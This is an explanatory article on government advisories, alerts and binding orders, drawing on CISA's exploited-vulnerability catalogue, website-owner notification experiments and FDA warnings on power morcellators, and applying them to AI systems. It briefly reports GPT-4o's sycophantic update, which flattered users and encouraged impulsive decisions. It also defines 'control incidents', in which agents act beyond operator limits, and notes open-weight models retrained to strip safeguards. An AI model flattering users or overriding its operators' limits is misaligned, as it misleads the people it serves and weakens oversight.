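# Government advisories and alerts as a response to hazards in AI systems

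## What a government advisory is and how it differs from an order

A government advisory is a government body's public warning or recommendation, which nobody is legally required to follow. Drug regulators, aviation authorities, consumer-safety agencies and cybersecurity agencies often issue advisories, usually because officials have learned of a danger in a product already in use. "Alert" and "bulletin" are common names for the short, urgent ones. A binding order is a rule, directive, recall order or ban that carries legal consequences for anyone who breaches it. In 2025 and 2026 governments used both on AI systems, including companion chatbots, image generators and AI agents, which use tools to take actions such as browsing, running code or sending messages.

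Most advisories concern a hazard, which is a property or behaviour of a product that could cause harm, whether or not it already has. An incident occurs when a hazard causes harm or breaks through a control. In guidance of October 2026, US officials used the term "control incident" for significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises limits its operator set. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not.

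Governments warn so often partly because warning is quick. A US federal agency must normally publish a proposed regulation and take comments from the people it would bind before making it final. Congress exempted guidance from that procedure. *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (Parrillo, 2019) cites estimates that an agency's guidance fills twenty, forty or even two hundred times as many pages as its regulations.

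### From general guidance to a ban

General guidance, the mildest instrument, gives advice on a whole class of situations and usually names no product. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance for companies that may need to recall a product, *Initiation of Voluntary Recalls Under 21 CFR Part 7, Subpart C*, carries a notice that it is "not binding on FDA or the public". An alert is more specific and names the product and the danger. Agencies use these terms differently. On its page *Cybersecurity Alerts & Advisories*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses "alert" for concise summaries of matters such as fixes that vendors have published, and "cybersecurity advisory" for in-depth reports.

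In US food and drug law, a recall is usually a voluntary action by the firm, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Recall policy* describes it, rather than a government order. The FDA may request a recall in urgent situations, but the section on FDA-requested recall requires it to find first that a product already in distribution presents a risk of illness, injury or gross deception, that the firm has not started a recall, and that the agency needs to act to protect public health. If the firm refuses, the FDA can go to court and seek seizure of the goods. The FDA's definitions, which the legal database Lexaris reproduces, limit "recall" to products that the agency considers unlawful and would take legal action against. A firm can therefore refuse a recall, but it would probably face a lawsuit.

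Binding directives have legal force but may apply to very few people. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020) describes a binding operational directive as a "compulsory direction to an agency" for protecting federal information systems. CISA issues these directives, and only civilian federal agencies have to obey them. When CISA announced one on cloud security, it urged all other organisations to adopt the same measures. A directive can also affect contractors through their contracts with agencies. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) explains that a directive of June 2026 does not apply to federal contractors, but that CISA told agencies to review their contracts with them. The same text can therefore be an order for some readers and an advisory for others, as with CISA's catalogue of software flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

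Compulsory recalls and bans are the furthest from an advisory. The FDA can require a recall of adulterated infant formula under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Infant Formula Recalls*. For medical devices, the code's *Medical Device Recall Authority* lets the agency order a company to stop distribution and notify people, then hold a hearing, and then order a recall. A ban goes further and forbids the sale or use of the product.

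### Who receives the warning

An advisory can go to the maker of a product, the organisation that operates it, or the person who uses it. For an aircraft, these are the manufacturer, the airline and the passenger. For an AI system, they are the developer (the company that trains the model), the deployer (an organisation that puts someone else's model or agent to use) and the user. The agency's choice matters because a maker can change the product for everybody, while an operator can restrict it or switch it off in one place. A user has to hear about the problem first, and can then do little except be careful or stop using the product.

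Officials often need several instruments for one hazard because no single one reaches everyone affected. In December 2021, researchers and attackers were both working on a serious flaw in Log4j, free logging software used in many Java programs. Mintz's *FTC Warns Companies to Remediate Log4j Security Vulnerability* (2022) describes three official responses. US and foreign cybersecurity agencies published a joint advisory recommending that affected organisations immediately apply patches or workarounds. CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to patch within days. Then the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, issued its own warning to companies. Akin Gump's *FTC Issues Stern Warning to Companies to Address Known Cybersecurity Vulnerability* dates CISA's alert to 23 December 2021 and the FTC's warning to 4 January 2022. The technical advice was nearly the same,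 but the consequences of ignoring it differed.

### Why anyone acts on a warning they may ignore

An advisory has no legal force, but it can change behaviour in four ways: it can alert people to the danger, damage a firm's reputation, make later inaction harder to defend in court, and lead the recipient to expect an order.

Information alone is the least reliable of these, even when it arrives promptly. The credit-reporting company Equifax received a US government alert about a software flaw on 9 March 2017. According to the FTC, its security team sent the alert to more than 400 employees, telling whoever was responsible to patch the flaw within 48 hours. Within a week the company scanned its network for the flaw, but the scanner was badly configured and missed a vulnerable system, which stayed unpatched.

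The FTC later built its complaint on Equifax's failure to patch a vulnerability that the alert had warned about, and Equifax agreed to pay $700 million to settle with federal and state authorities over the exposure of 147 million people's data. A company that has received an official warning cannot plausibly argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. The FTC made this point explicit in *FTC warns companies to remediate Log4j security vulnerability* (2022), where it cited the Equifax settlement and told companies to act "to avoid FTC legal action". The notice was formally a warning, but companies had good reason to expect a lawsuit if they ignored it.

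An advisory can damage a firm's reputation without any involvement from a court. Gellhorn (1973), in *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies*, gave the example of Bon Vivant, a soup company ruined after the FDA announced botulin in some of its cans. The FDA meant to warn people of an imminent threat to life, and the ruin was a side effect. Gellhorn thought the coercive effect of publicity depended on how strongly the public disapproves of the conduct, how much the firm needs its good name, how far the damage spreads beyond the offending activity, and how likely the news is to reach the public. Whether the news reaches the public can matter more than the content of the warning. The US Public Health Service had officially called heavy smoking a cause of lung cancer in 1957. Its 1964 report only reviewed existing studies, but officials prepared it in conspicuous secrecy and released it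 on a Saturday to catch the Sunday papers, and cigarette sales slumped.

Firms have little protection against this kind of pressure. The law professor Nathan Cortez, who examined more than two dozen court challenges to agency publicity, found judges very reluctant to review it. A firm's share price can fall sharply on news of a preliminary investigation, before the agency has found any wrongdoing.

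Scholars disagree about whether agencies should govern by hinting at future orders. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defended the practice for rapidly changing industries, where the facts are unclear and a formal rule might lock in a mistake, but found it much harder to justify in settled industries. Responding to Wu, Brito (2014) described such threats as "completely unenforceable" and noted that agencies often choose informal methods to avoid review of their decisions. If Brito is right about enforceability, agencies face a practical problem as well as a constitutional one, because a company will respond to a threat only if it expects consequences.

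Parrillo's evidence suggests that this belief varies fairly predictably. In interviews with 135 people across eight regulatory fields, Parrillo found that companies often feel overwhelming pressure to follow guidance that is officially optional. The pressure is strong where a firm needs the agency's approval before it can sell, where it deals with the same officials year after year, where its own compliance staff want to follow the guidance, or where an enforcement case would be expensive even if the firm won. Parrillo lists FTC consumer protection among the fields where the pressure is weak, which may help explain why the FTC included the size of the Equifax settlement in its Log4j warning.

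### Timing, and the problem of cause

A hazard arises, someone detects it, someone reports it to the government, it becomes public, and behaviour changes. Some of these events may never happen, or they may happen in a different order, such as when the public notices a fault before any official does. The gaps between them can last from hours to years and have different remedies. If a company withholds a discovery for six months, a duty to report might help, but better-written bulletins won't. The gap most relevant to an advisory is its response time, measured from publication to a measurable change in what its addressees do.

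Even a short response time doesn't show that an advisory worked, because the news that prompted officials to issue it may have prompted everyone else to act too. Australian prescriptions of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone fell around the time of the national regulator's warning in December 2007, but *Utilisation trends of rosiglitazone and pioglitazone in Australia* found that the decline had begun before the warning. Its explanation is that doctors had already seen the medical literature and the warnings from American and European regulators. *Impact of Safety-Related Regulatory Action on Clinical Practice*, a review of 50 articles on drug warnings, found none that could rule out other factors.

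A comparison group helps because it gives an estimate of what would have happened anyway. Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation*, took 24 months of prescriptions before each advisory and projected the trend forward. They left out the month of the advisory as a transition and compared the projection with actual use over the next 11 months. Then they did the same for a country that had issued no such advisory, and subtracted:

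estimated effect = (% gap between actual and projected use, warned country) − (% gap, comparison country)

If prescriptions end up 12% below projection in the warned country and 5% below in the other, the estimated effect of the advisory is a fall of 7 percentage points, not the 12% that a simple before-and-after comparison would give. Morrow and colleagues estimated an average fall of 5.83% (95% confidence interval 0.73% to 10.93%) across 20 advisories that gave no advice about dosage.

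The method has limits. Doctors in the comparison country may read about the foreign warning, which would make the advisory look less effective than it was, so the researchers preferred countries where they expected less spillover. For ten of the 24 advisories they studied, they had to compare against an earlier period instead of another country. They also excluded advisories issued within six months of another intervention. This makes the advisories' effect easier to isolate, but readers can infer little from the estimate about cases where a warning, a scandal and a threatened ban all arrive in the same week.

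Researchers can also compare groups within a population. In July 2011 both Australia and the UK warned of a link between the diabetes drug pioglitazone and bladder cancer, but Australia stressed the higher risk to men and the UK urged care with the elderly. In *Pioglitazone use in Australia and the United Kingdom following drug safety advisories*, Kemp-Casey, Mintzes and colleagues (2022) used that difference to test whether wording affects which patients stop getting a drug. For AI, there will often be no comparison country, since a developer can change a model on its own servers for the whole world at once. Rival models that received no warning are probably the nearest substitute, but not a very good one, because their developers may also hear of the warning and respond to it.

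### How a developer changes a model already in use

A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and users reach it over the internet. The developer can change the model's behavior most quickly by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each user's message. The developer can also use filters, which are separate programs that block certain requests or answers, or return to an earlier version of the model, which is called a rollback. Retraining changes the model itself and generally takes longest. These changes are similar to a "correction" under FDA rules, which means repairing or modifying a product without physically removing it.

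Developers can also limit access to the model without changing it. In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) listed restrictions on particular users, frequency of use, features and permitted uses, with complete shutdown as the last resort. They warned that customers may depend on the model, so developers should arrange fallbacks in advance. They also expected companies to hesitate for fear of harming their reputation and finances and falling behind less careful competitors.

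In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and fully withdrew it within about five days, with no government warning. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported on 29 April that free users already had the old version back and that paying users would follow later that day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience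 at 500 million people a week and said that it was also refining its training methods.

A fix won't always come within five days. OpenAI had a previous version ready to restore, and the fault was easy to see. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes growing concern among users, AI experts and former executives. Before launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI sided with them. A hazard that people enjoy or can't see might have stayed in service far longer, and an outside warning would have been more useful in that case.

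A developer's ability to fix its model quickly also complicates the decision to publish. In *Adverse Agency Publicity* (1973), the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended that if a firm under investigation can prevent harm by stopping immediately, the agency should, where feasible, give it the chance to do so instead of publicising the case. A developer that can change its model overnight could readily accept such an offer, but other developers whose models have the same fault may then never hear about it.

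None of these repairs reaches the copies of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. Whoever runs a copy writes its system prompt and decides whether to use any filters. The developer can withdraw the old version from its site and publish a retrained one, but nobody has to install it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that hosts of closed models can roll out a fix to everyone, while open-weight developers cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. Download sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model, which deters casual users, but determined ones can still find copies elsewhere. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that other people can retrain the copy, remove its safety mechanisms, build it into an agent and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*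 (2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained specifically to disable safeguards.

Officials who issue an advisory about an open-weight model have to persuade each organisation that runs a copy, and they may struggle to find out whether they have succeeded. The developer has no central view of who is using the model or how. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests some partial substitutes, such as hidden fingerprints that let investigators trace a modified copy to its source, and inferring misuse from the abuse that developers see on comparable hosted systems. These methods can expose kinds of misuse, but they don't show how many copies are still running, and without that count nobody can properly measure the response time.

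## Software flaws: one list, binding for some and advisory for others

Outsiders can count unpatched software far more easily than copies of an AI model. They can often scan the internet for servers running a vulnerable program, then scan again later to see who has fixed it. Software flaws are therefore a good way to measure how people respond to official warnings. CISA keeps one public list of flaws whose deadlines bind US federal civilian agencies and are only advice for everybody else. Both groups can read the same warning on the same day, which makes the list the nearest thing to a natural experiment in government advisories.

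### What CISA puts on the list

CISA opened the list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, in November 2021. Tens of thousands of new software flaws become public every year, but attackers use less than 4% of them, according to the FAQ for *BOD 22-01*, the directive that created the catalogue. Of the flaws they exploited, attackers used 42% on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days. An organisation that repaired flaws strictly in order of technical severity could spend weeks on ones that nobody was attacking.

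CISA adds a flaw to the list if it has an identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) register, there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it in the wild, and there is a clear remedy, such as a vendor update. Demonstration code and scanning alone don't count as evidence of exploitation, but a failed attack does, as *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) explains. Severity isn't a condition, partly because attackers often chain several moderate flaws together.

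The evidence comes from vendors, researchers, other governments, paid intelligence services and CISA's own daily searches. When a news report mentions attacks, CISA's analysts check the original source and leave the flaw off the list if they doubt the claim. Once they have good evidence, they aim to update the list within 24 hours. They remove an entry only if the vendor's fix causes a worse problem than the flaw.

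Each entry is short. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) lists its fields as the identifier, the vendor, the product, a description, the required action and the date by which federal agencies must take it. Since October 2023 CISA has also marked flaws that criminals use for ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. CISA adds new entries in small batches. On 18 August 2026, for example, it announced four, in products from Microsoft, Broadcom and Apple (CISA, 2026). By design, the catalogue includes a flaw only after attackers have used it against someone.

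### An order for agencies and advice for everyone else

Under Binding Operational Directive 22-01, federal civilian agencies had two weeks to fix a newly listed flaw, or six months if its identifier was assigned before 2021. CISA could change these deadlines in cases of grave risk, and Edwards found that from about spring 2022 CISA mostly allowed three weeks. The directive also covered systems that outside companies hosted for an agency. An agency that couldn't patch a machine in time had to take it off the network, and CISA granted no waivers.

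Agencies had a legal duty to follow the directive, but according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, it did not penalise those that missed a deadline. Agencies had to report their progress regularly, and CISA sent a yearly status report to the Secretary of Homeland Security, the White House budget director and the National Cyber Director. An agency that failed to comply might therefore have to explain itself to senior officials.

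Everyone else faced even less pressure. When CISA (2021) announced the directive, it said it "strongly recommends" that businesses and state and local governments prioritize the listed flaws and sign up for updates.

On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced the directive with a new one, 26-04. Toulas (2026), in *CISA tells govt agencies to patch critical exploited flaws in 3 days*, quoted CISA's statement that the new directive "supersedes and revokes" both 22-01 and a 2019 directive on internet-facing systems. The catalogue itself continues, but a flaw's presence on it no longer settles the deadline. Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the deadline depends on four things:

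- whether the affected machine is exposed to the public internet
- whether the flaw is in the catalogue
- whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack
- whether a successful attacker gains partial or total control of the machine

CISA publishes the answers about the flaw itself, and each agency has to work out which of its machines are exposed.

The shortest deadline, three days, applies to a catalogued flaw on an exposed machine if attackers can automate the attack or gain total control. According to SecurityWeek, some flaws outside the catalogue also get priority if the machine is exposed and an automated attack would give total control. Lower-risk flaws get 14 or 60 days. When a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency must also check whether anyone broke in before it installed the patch.

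CISA said it made the change because attackers' use of AI may leave less time between the release of a patch and the first attack. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* calls the new deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns that companies may mistake them for a schedule that everyone has to follow. CISA's acting director, Nick Anderson, did urge all partners to adopt similar measures, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a November alert on AI attack tools, also refers every organisation to the directive. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new timelines, so repair figures from 2025 and earlier reflect the old ones.

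### Listed flaws against unlisted ones

Edwards's study for Bitsight, a company that scans the whole internet to assess organisations' security, gives the most detailed comparison. It covers about 1.4 million organisations in 2023 and 7,772 flaws, of which 195 were in the catalogue. The scans covered only internet-facing systems and flaws that Bitsight could detect without breaking in, so most software on office computers is missing. Edwards also left out internet and cloud service providers.

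Many of the flaws were still open when the study ended. Simply averaging the completed repairs would make everyone look quick, because the slowest cases would drop out. Edwards instead used the Kaplan-Meier method, a statistical technique that medical researchers often use to study patients' survival. At each point in time when someone makes a repair, the method updates the share of flaws still open:

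share still open = previous share × (1 − repairs ÷ flaws still open and under observation)

Suppose a scanner finds 100 vulnerable systems and their owners repair 10 in the first week. The share still unrepaired is 90%. The scanner then loses track of ten others, leaving 80, and owners repair 8 of those in the second week. The new share is 90% × (1 − 8/80), or 81%. The median repair time is the time it takes for the share to fall to 50%.

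By this measure the median was 174 days for listed flaws and 621 days for unlisted ones. Listing can't account for the whole difference, since attackers were already using the listed flaws and many would have received news coverage without CISA. Listed flaws were also more severe, with nearly 60% of those in Bitsight's sample rated "critical", the top rating, compared with 30% of the others. When Edwards compared flaws of equal severity, organisations repaired listed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast as unlisted ones and listed high-severity flaws 1.8 times as fast. For medium-severity flaws there was almost no difference.

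The medium-severity result counts against the view that the list itself changes behaviour. A listing should matter most for a flaw that seems minor, because its severity score doesn't show that attackers are using it. CISA built the catalogue partly so that organisations wouldn't overlook such flaws. If organisations were taking their priorities from CISA, they should have repaired these flaws faster too.

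Among listed flaws, organisations repaired those with a known ransomware link 2.5 times as fast, on average, as the others. CISA did not publish its ransomware markings until October 2023, near the end of the period Edwards studied, so most organisations were probably responding to the attacks, or news of them, rather than to the markings. Danger and publicity can evidently produce a difference in repair speed about as large as the one between listed and unlisted critical flaws.

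Edwards counted the 174 days from when Bitsight detected a flaw at an organisation, which could be well before or after CISA listed it, so the figure does not measure how quickly organisations responded to the advisory. Patches have also often been available for months by the time a flaw is listed. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) compared patch dates with the earliest recorded evidence of exploitation, which for most flaws was a catalogue listing. Where it could establish the order, the patch came before that evidence for 307 flaws and after it for 59. In the 307 cases, the patch had been out for a median of 188 days. Many organisations that still had the flaw on the day it was listed had already ignored the vendor's notice for months, which makes them harder to persuade than software users in general.

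### Agencies against everyone else

Comparing federal agencies with other organisations removes most of these difficulties. Both groups face the same flaw, with the same patch, publicity and attackers. Both can read the same entry, but only the agencies have to act on it.

Edwards found that agencies repaired 63% more of the listed flaws by CISA's deadline than other organisations did, an average gap of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies met it only 53.6% of the time despite their legal duty to do so, compared with 34.2% for other organisations. Across all organisations, only 40% of repairs met the deadline.

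The order probably explains some of the 15 points, but agencies differ from other organisations in ways that could also speed up repairs. In Bitsight's data, organisations with more employees repair listed flaws faster, and federal agencies tend to be large. CISA also gave agencies dashboards that flagged listed flaws on their networks. Edwards compared the groups only on listed flaws. A firmer test would subtract any lead the agencies also had on unlisted flaws, much as Morrow and colleagues subtracted the change in a comparison country.

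In the study, government bodies as a whole were among the slower sectors, and Edwards attributed this to state and local governments, which the directive doesn't bind. This suggests that the directive made a difference, because those governments resemble federal agencies more than private companies do, although many have smaller staffs and budgets. Overall, the evidence that the directive had an effect is fairly good, and it is stronger than the evidence that the list affected readers who were free to ignore it.

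### Repairs in 2025

More recent figures measure from the date of listing, so they are closer to a true response time. The security company Qualys analysed more than a billion repair records over four years for Verizon's annual report on data breaches. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reported that in 2025, 35% of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, compared with 27% in 2024. About 9% stayed open with no sign of repair. Before 2025, organisations had been getting faster each year.

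Verizon's other measures also worsened. CyberScoop reported that the more than 13,000 organisations in its sample fully repaired 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 to 43 days. Abbasi, by contrast, gives a steady median of 9 days from detection to closure. The two figures probably differ because an organisation can close one case quickly and still take weeks to clear the flaw from all its machines. Verizon also found that exploiting software flaws had become the main way for attackers to break in. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) attributed this to slow patching rather than to attackers' use of AI to find flaws, because the data predate the surge in such use.

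Abbasi attributes the slower repairs to workload rather than reduced effort. Qualys counted 295.8 million cases of listed flaws in 2024 and 527.3 million in 2025. Organisations closed more of them than ever but fell further behind. The count is an imperfect measure of what any one organisation faces, because it can rise when CISA lists more flaws or flaws in more popular products, or when Qualys scans more machines. Qualys is also a vendor with an interest in automated repair, the remedy Abbasi proposes.

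If the workload explanation is right, an advisory like the catalogue becomes less useful as the number of urgent repairs grows, because its value lies in telling people which few flaws to repair first. In 2025, some organisations repaired 63.7 million cases, about 12% of the total, before CISA listed the flaw. A study that counted those repairs as responses to the catalogue would overstate its effect.

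### Warning the owners directly

Readers of a public list must also work out whether it applies to them. They need to know which products they run and where, and the experts Edwards consulted thought many organisations lack the tools to see this. Equifax had the same trouble in 2017, when its scanner missed a vulnerable system. An agency can avoid the problem by finding the exposed machine itself and writing to the owner. CISA began doing this in March 2023 through its voluntary Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot, which warns organisations about flaws that ransomware criminals use.

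Academic researchers have tested direct warnings by randomly choosing who receives one. In 2016, two teams published large experiments of this kind.

Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, notified thousands of parties about security problems in their networks and varied the notices to see what made them effective. More detailed messages led to more repairs, but repeating the message had no effect, according to a review by Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020), *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*. Of the recipients who answered questions afterwards, 46% said they had already known about the problem but only 16% had tried to fix it, so ignorance wasn't the obstacle for many of them.

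In *Hey, You Have a Problem*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2016) looked for channels for warning the owners of vulnerable websites on a large scale. Only 2,064 of their 35,832 reports (5.8%) reached someone. Owners who read the report fixed the problem about 40% of the time. After a month, 74.5% of the web applications in the study were still open to attack.

A quarter of the applications had therefore become safe. But 40% of 2,064 is about 826 repairs, or 2.3% of the reports sent, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from something other than the warnings. Comparison with the control group confirmed this, since the notified sites did better by a statistically significant but marginal amount.

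In *Didn't You Hear Me?*, the same group (Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues) tried again with more than 24,000 domains to find out why warnings have so little effect. In a small part of that work, described by Maass and colleagues, the researchers looked up contact details by hand for owners who hadn't reacted to an automated email, then tried letters, telephone calls and social media. All 91 emails arrived, but the post office returned 18 of the 67 letters. The experiment couldn't settle which channel works best, because it spread 364 messages over ten groups and included only unresponsive owners.

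### Letters, emails and descriptions of attacks

Germany is a convenient place to study the question because almost every website owner there must publish a working postal address. Maass, Clement and Hollick (2021), in *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day*, studied 1,359 German operators whose websites were leaking information such as server settings, source code or whole databases. They randomly assigned the operators to receive a letter, an email or nothing. Some messages also described how an attacker could use the leak. They sent the messages once, in June 2018, and checked the sites every night for a month.

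| Message | Operators | Repaired within a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letter | 287 | 64.3% |
| Letter with attack description | 213 | 51.9% |
| Email with attack description | 280 | 40.4% |
| Email | 275 | 39.3% |
| No message | 304 | 4.3% |

Every version of the message worked far better than sending none, and the plain letter worked best. Some of the letter's advantage came from being noticed more often. Among the 305 recipients who replied or opened the researchers' online checking page, 90.3% of those sent letters made the repair, compared with 85.3% of those sent emails, a much smaller gap than in the full sample. This comparison is only a rough guide because these were the most motivated recipients. Sending 500 letters cost about €400 and took around five hours of printing and stuffing envelopes, which an agency could easily justify for a serious flaw.

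Oddly, describing the danger made the letters less effective. The drop came almost entirely from one kind of leak, a page that displays the server's software settings, which is less obviously dangerous than an exposed database. Recipients may have taken the description for a scare tactic like those scammers use, or the details may have made the problem seem milder than a bare statement that the information should not be public. The same words did not make emails less effective, and the researchers' only suggested explanation was that different people within an organisation open the post. The finding is at least a reason to test the wording of an official alert before sending it to thousands of people.

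### The sender and the threat of a fine

The largest of the German experiments tested whether it matters who sends a warning and whether the warning mentions the law. Maass and colleagues scanned about 1.3 million German websites for a fault in their use of Google Analytics, a service that records visitors' behaviour. On 12.7% of the sites, the owner had not switched on a setting that shortens visitors' internet addresses before Google stores them. A German court had recently ruled that this omission broke data-protection law. The fault was easy to detect from outside and to fix.

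The researchers took 4,754 of these sites, with 4,594 owners, and randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of 18 versions of the warning. The versions varied in medium (letter or email), sender (a computer science group, a law group at another university, or a private citizen) and wording. The first wording mentioned only visitors' privacy, the second said the site was violating the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, and the third added that fines could reach 4% of annual turnover. A month later, the researchers sent a reminder to owners who had done nothing.

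By mistake, every reminder letter from the law group mentioned the fines, whatever the first letter had said. The results from before the reminders are therefore the cleanest:

| Feature of the message | Version | Repaired before the reminder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | Letter | 44.4% |
| | Email | 33.7% |
| Sender | Law group | 45.0% |
| | Private citizen | 40.1% |
| | Computer science group | 38.6% |
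| Wording | GDPR and fines | 49.9% |
| | GDPR | 43.4% |
| | Privacy only | 30.4% |
| No message | | 7% |

The wording made the biggest difference. Naming the law raised repairs by 13 percentage points over an appeal to privacy, and mentioning the fines added another 6.5 points. The features also reinforced one another. In the first five weeks, 60.6% of owners made the repair after a letter from the law group mentioning fines, against 18.0% after an email from the computer scientists about privacy. By the end of the study, after the reminder, those figures rose to 76.3% and 33.9%. The final rate was 56.6% across all notified owners, compared with 9.2% in the control group.

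The evidence that the sender matters is weaker. Only the gap between the law group and the computer scientists was statistically significant, and three earlier studies, one of which worked with Google, had found little difference between senders. Maass and colleagues suggest that a sender's fame matters less than whether the sender could plausibly impose consequences. Their follow-up survey is consistent with this, since owners rated the private citizen the least trustworthy sender but acted on the citizen's messages about as often as on the others. Some may have feared that a stranger who paid to mail a letter about a legal breach was about to sue.

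Most of the 477 survey answers came from people who had learned something new. Only 12.7% had known that the setting was off, and almost a fifth hadn't known that their site used Google Analytics. This limits what officials can learn from the experiment about famous flaws. When another team warned operators about Heartbleed, a widely reported flaw of 2014, all 17 who answered its questions already knew about it. Such people would learn nothing from a second notice, though it might still worry them. In the German survey, 84.8% of owners wanted future warnings by email and 28.2% by letter (they could choose both), even though letters had got more of them to act.

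Reminders seem to help, although the studies disagree. Li and colleagues found no effect and Stock and colleagues found a small one, but in the Google Analytics experiment 29.7% of the sites that were still non-compliant after the first message complied after the second. The effect of practical help is harder to establish. Nearly half of the notified owners used an online tool that the researchers had built to check whether a site was compliant, and those who used it were more likely to fix the problem. But the most motivated owners were also the most likely to try the tool. When Çetin and colleagues gave a checking tool to only some recipients, they found no significant difference between the groups.

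The German results are probably at the high end of what a message can achieve. Both experiments used faults that an owner could fix in minutes without breaking anything else, and the researchers looked up each address by hand. Replacing an old server that other programs depend on takes much more work. The effect of naming the law should carry over best to cases where a law already applies. An official can then cite the existing duty in the warning, as the FTC did over Log4j, without needing new power to give orders.

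Where even that fails, whoever controls the connection can act without the owner's agreement. In *Tell Me You Fixed It*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) found that quarantine worked better than email. In quarantine, an internet provider cuts off a vulnerable customer's access until the customer has fixed the problem.

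## Medical products: safety communications and what doctors did next

Doctors are easier to warn than website owners because regulators can identify them. Hospitals and insurers also record most operations and prescriptions, so researchers can check what changed after a warning. But a doctor who gives up one treatment usually has to choose another, which has its own risks. In 2014 the FDA warned surgeons about a tool called the power morcellator. Most of them stopped using it within a year, and researchers have since argued about whether patients benefited.

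### A tool that could spread a hidden cancer

A power morcellator is a tube with a spinning blade. Surgeons use it in keyhole (laparoscopic) surgery to cut up a uterus, or the fibroids growing in one, and remove the pieces through small incisions. Fibroids are benign, but a rare cancer called uterine sarcoma can look just like them before the operation. If the blade cuts into a sarcoma, it can scatter cancerous tissue around the abdomen and make the patient much less likely to survive.

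The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reconstructed the history in *Cancer Risk Led FDA to Warn Against Certain Uses of Power Morcellators* (2017). FDA officials had known since they cleared the first morcellator for sale in 1991 that the device could spread tissue. They considered the danger small because they thought hidden sarcomas were very rare, with published estimates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 women. There were some signs that they were underestimating the risk. A 2012 study of 1,091 morcellations at one hospital found hidden sarcomas at nine times the rate doctors were quoting to patients.

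The FDA first heard in November 2013 of an operation that might have spread a cancer in this way. The patient was Amy Reed, a physician, and the Wall Street Journal reported her case in December. Reed and her husband, the heart surgeon Hooman Noorchashm, campaigned for a ban (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2015). The Cancer Letter's *GAO report* (2017) credits their campaign and extensive media coverage with prompting the FDA's review.

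On 17 April 2014 the FDA published a safety communication that discouraged surgeons from using power morcellators on fibroids. The agency estimated that 1 in 350 women having surgery for fibroids had a hidden sarcoma. It also wrote to manufacturers and strongly recommended that they review their labels.

Johnson & Johnson was the biggest maker of the devices, according to Newser's *Johnson & Johnson Halts Sales of Key Surgery Tools* (2014). Its subsidiary Ethicon suspended worldwide sales on 30 April, 13 days after the FDA's communication. Ethicon told hospitals in its *Important Customer Communication* (2014) that it was acting to align with the FDA's recommendation and its own internal investigations. Hospitals could keep the devices they had. An FDA expert panel met on 10 and 11 July, and at the end of the month Ethicon asked hospitals to return those devices too. Ethicon wrote in its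 *Field Safety Notice* (2014) that it still believed the devices worked as intended but thought the balance of risk and benefit was too uncertain.

On 24 November 2014 the FDA issued a stronger communication warning against using the device in most women with fibroids. It also published guidance asking manufacturers to add a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, within 120 days. Associated Press' *FDA strengthens warning on device linked to cancer* (2014) quoted an FDA official as saying that the agency had never before put a safety recommendation into effect immediately. Immediate effect meant only that the FDA skipped the usual public comment on a draft. The guidance still wasn't legally enforceable, but all seven companies still selling the devices for general or gynaecological surgery followed it. Parrillo's research on optional guidance would predict this, since device makers need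 the FDA's clearance for their next product.

### The argument over 1 in 350

The FDA's estimate came from nine studies, which Ethicon listed in its April letter. They covered 9,160 women, of whom 26 had a sarcoma. No study found more than seven cases, so a few more or fewer would have changed the estimate considerably. One professional society told the FDA that the agency's search terms had probably missed relevant studies, and proposed a risk between 1 in 1,500 and 1 in 2,000. FDA officials acknowledged that they had few studies, but told the GAO that more recent research was mostly consistent with their estimate.

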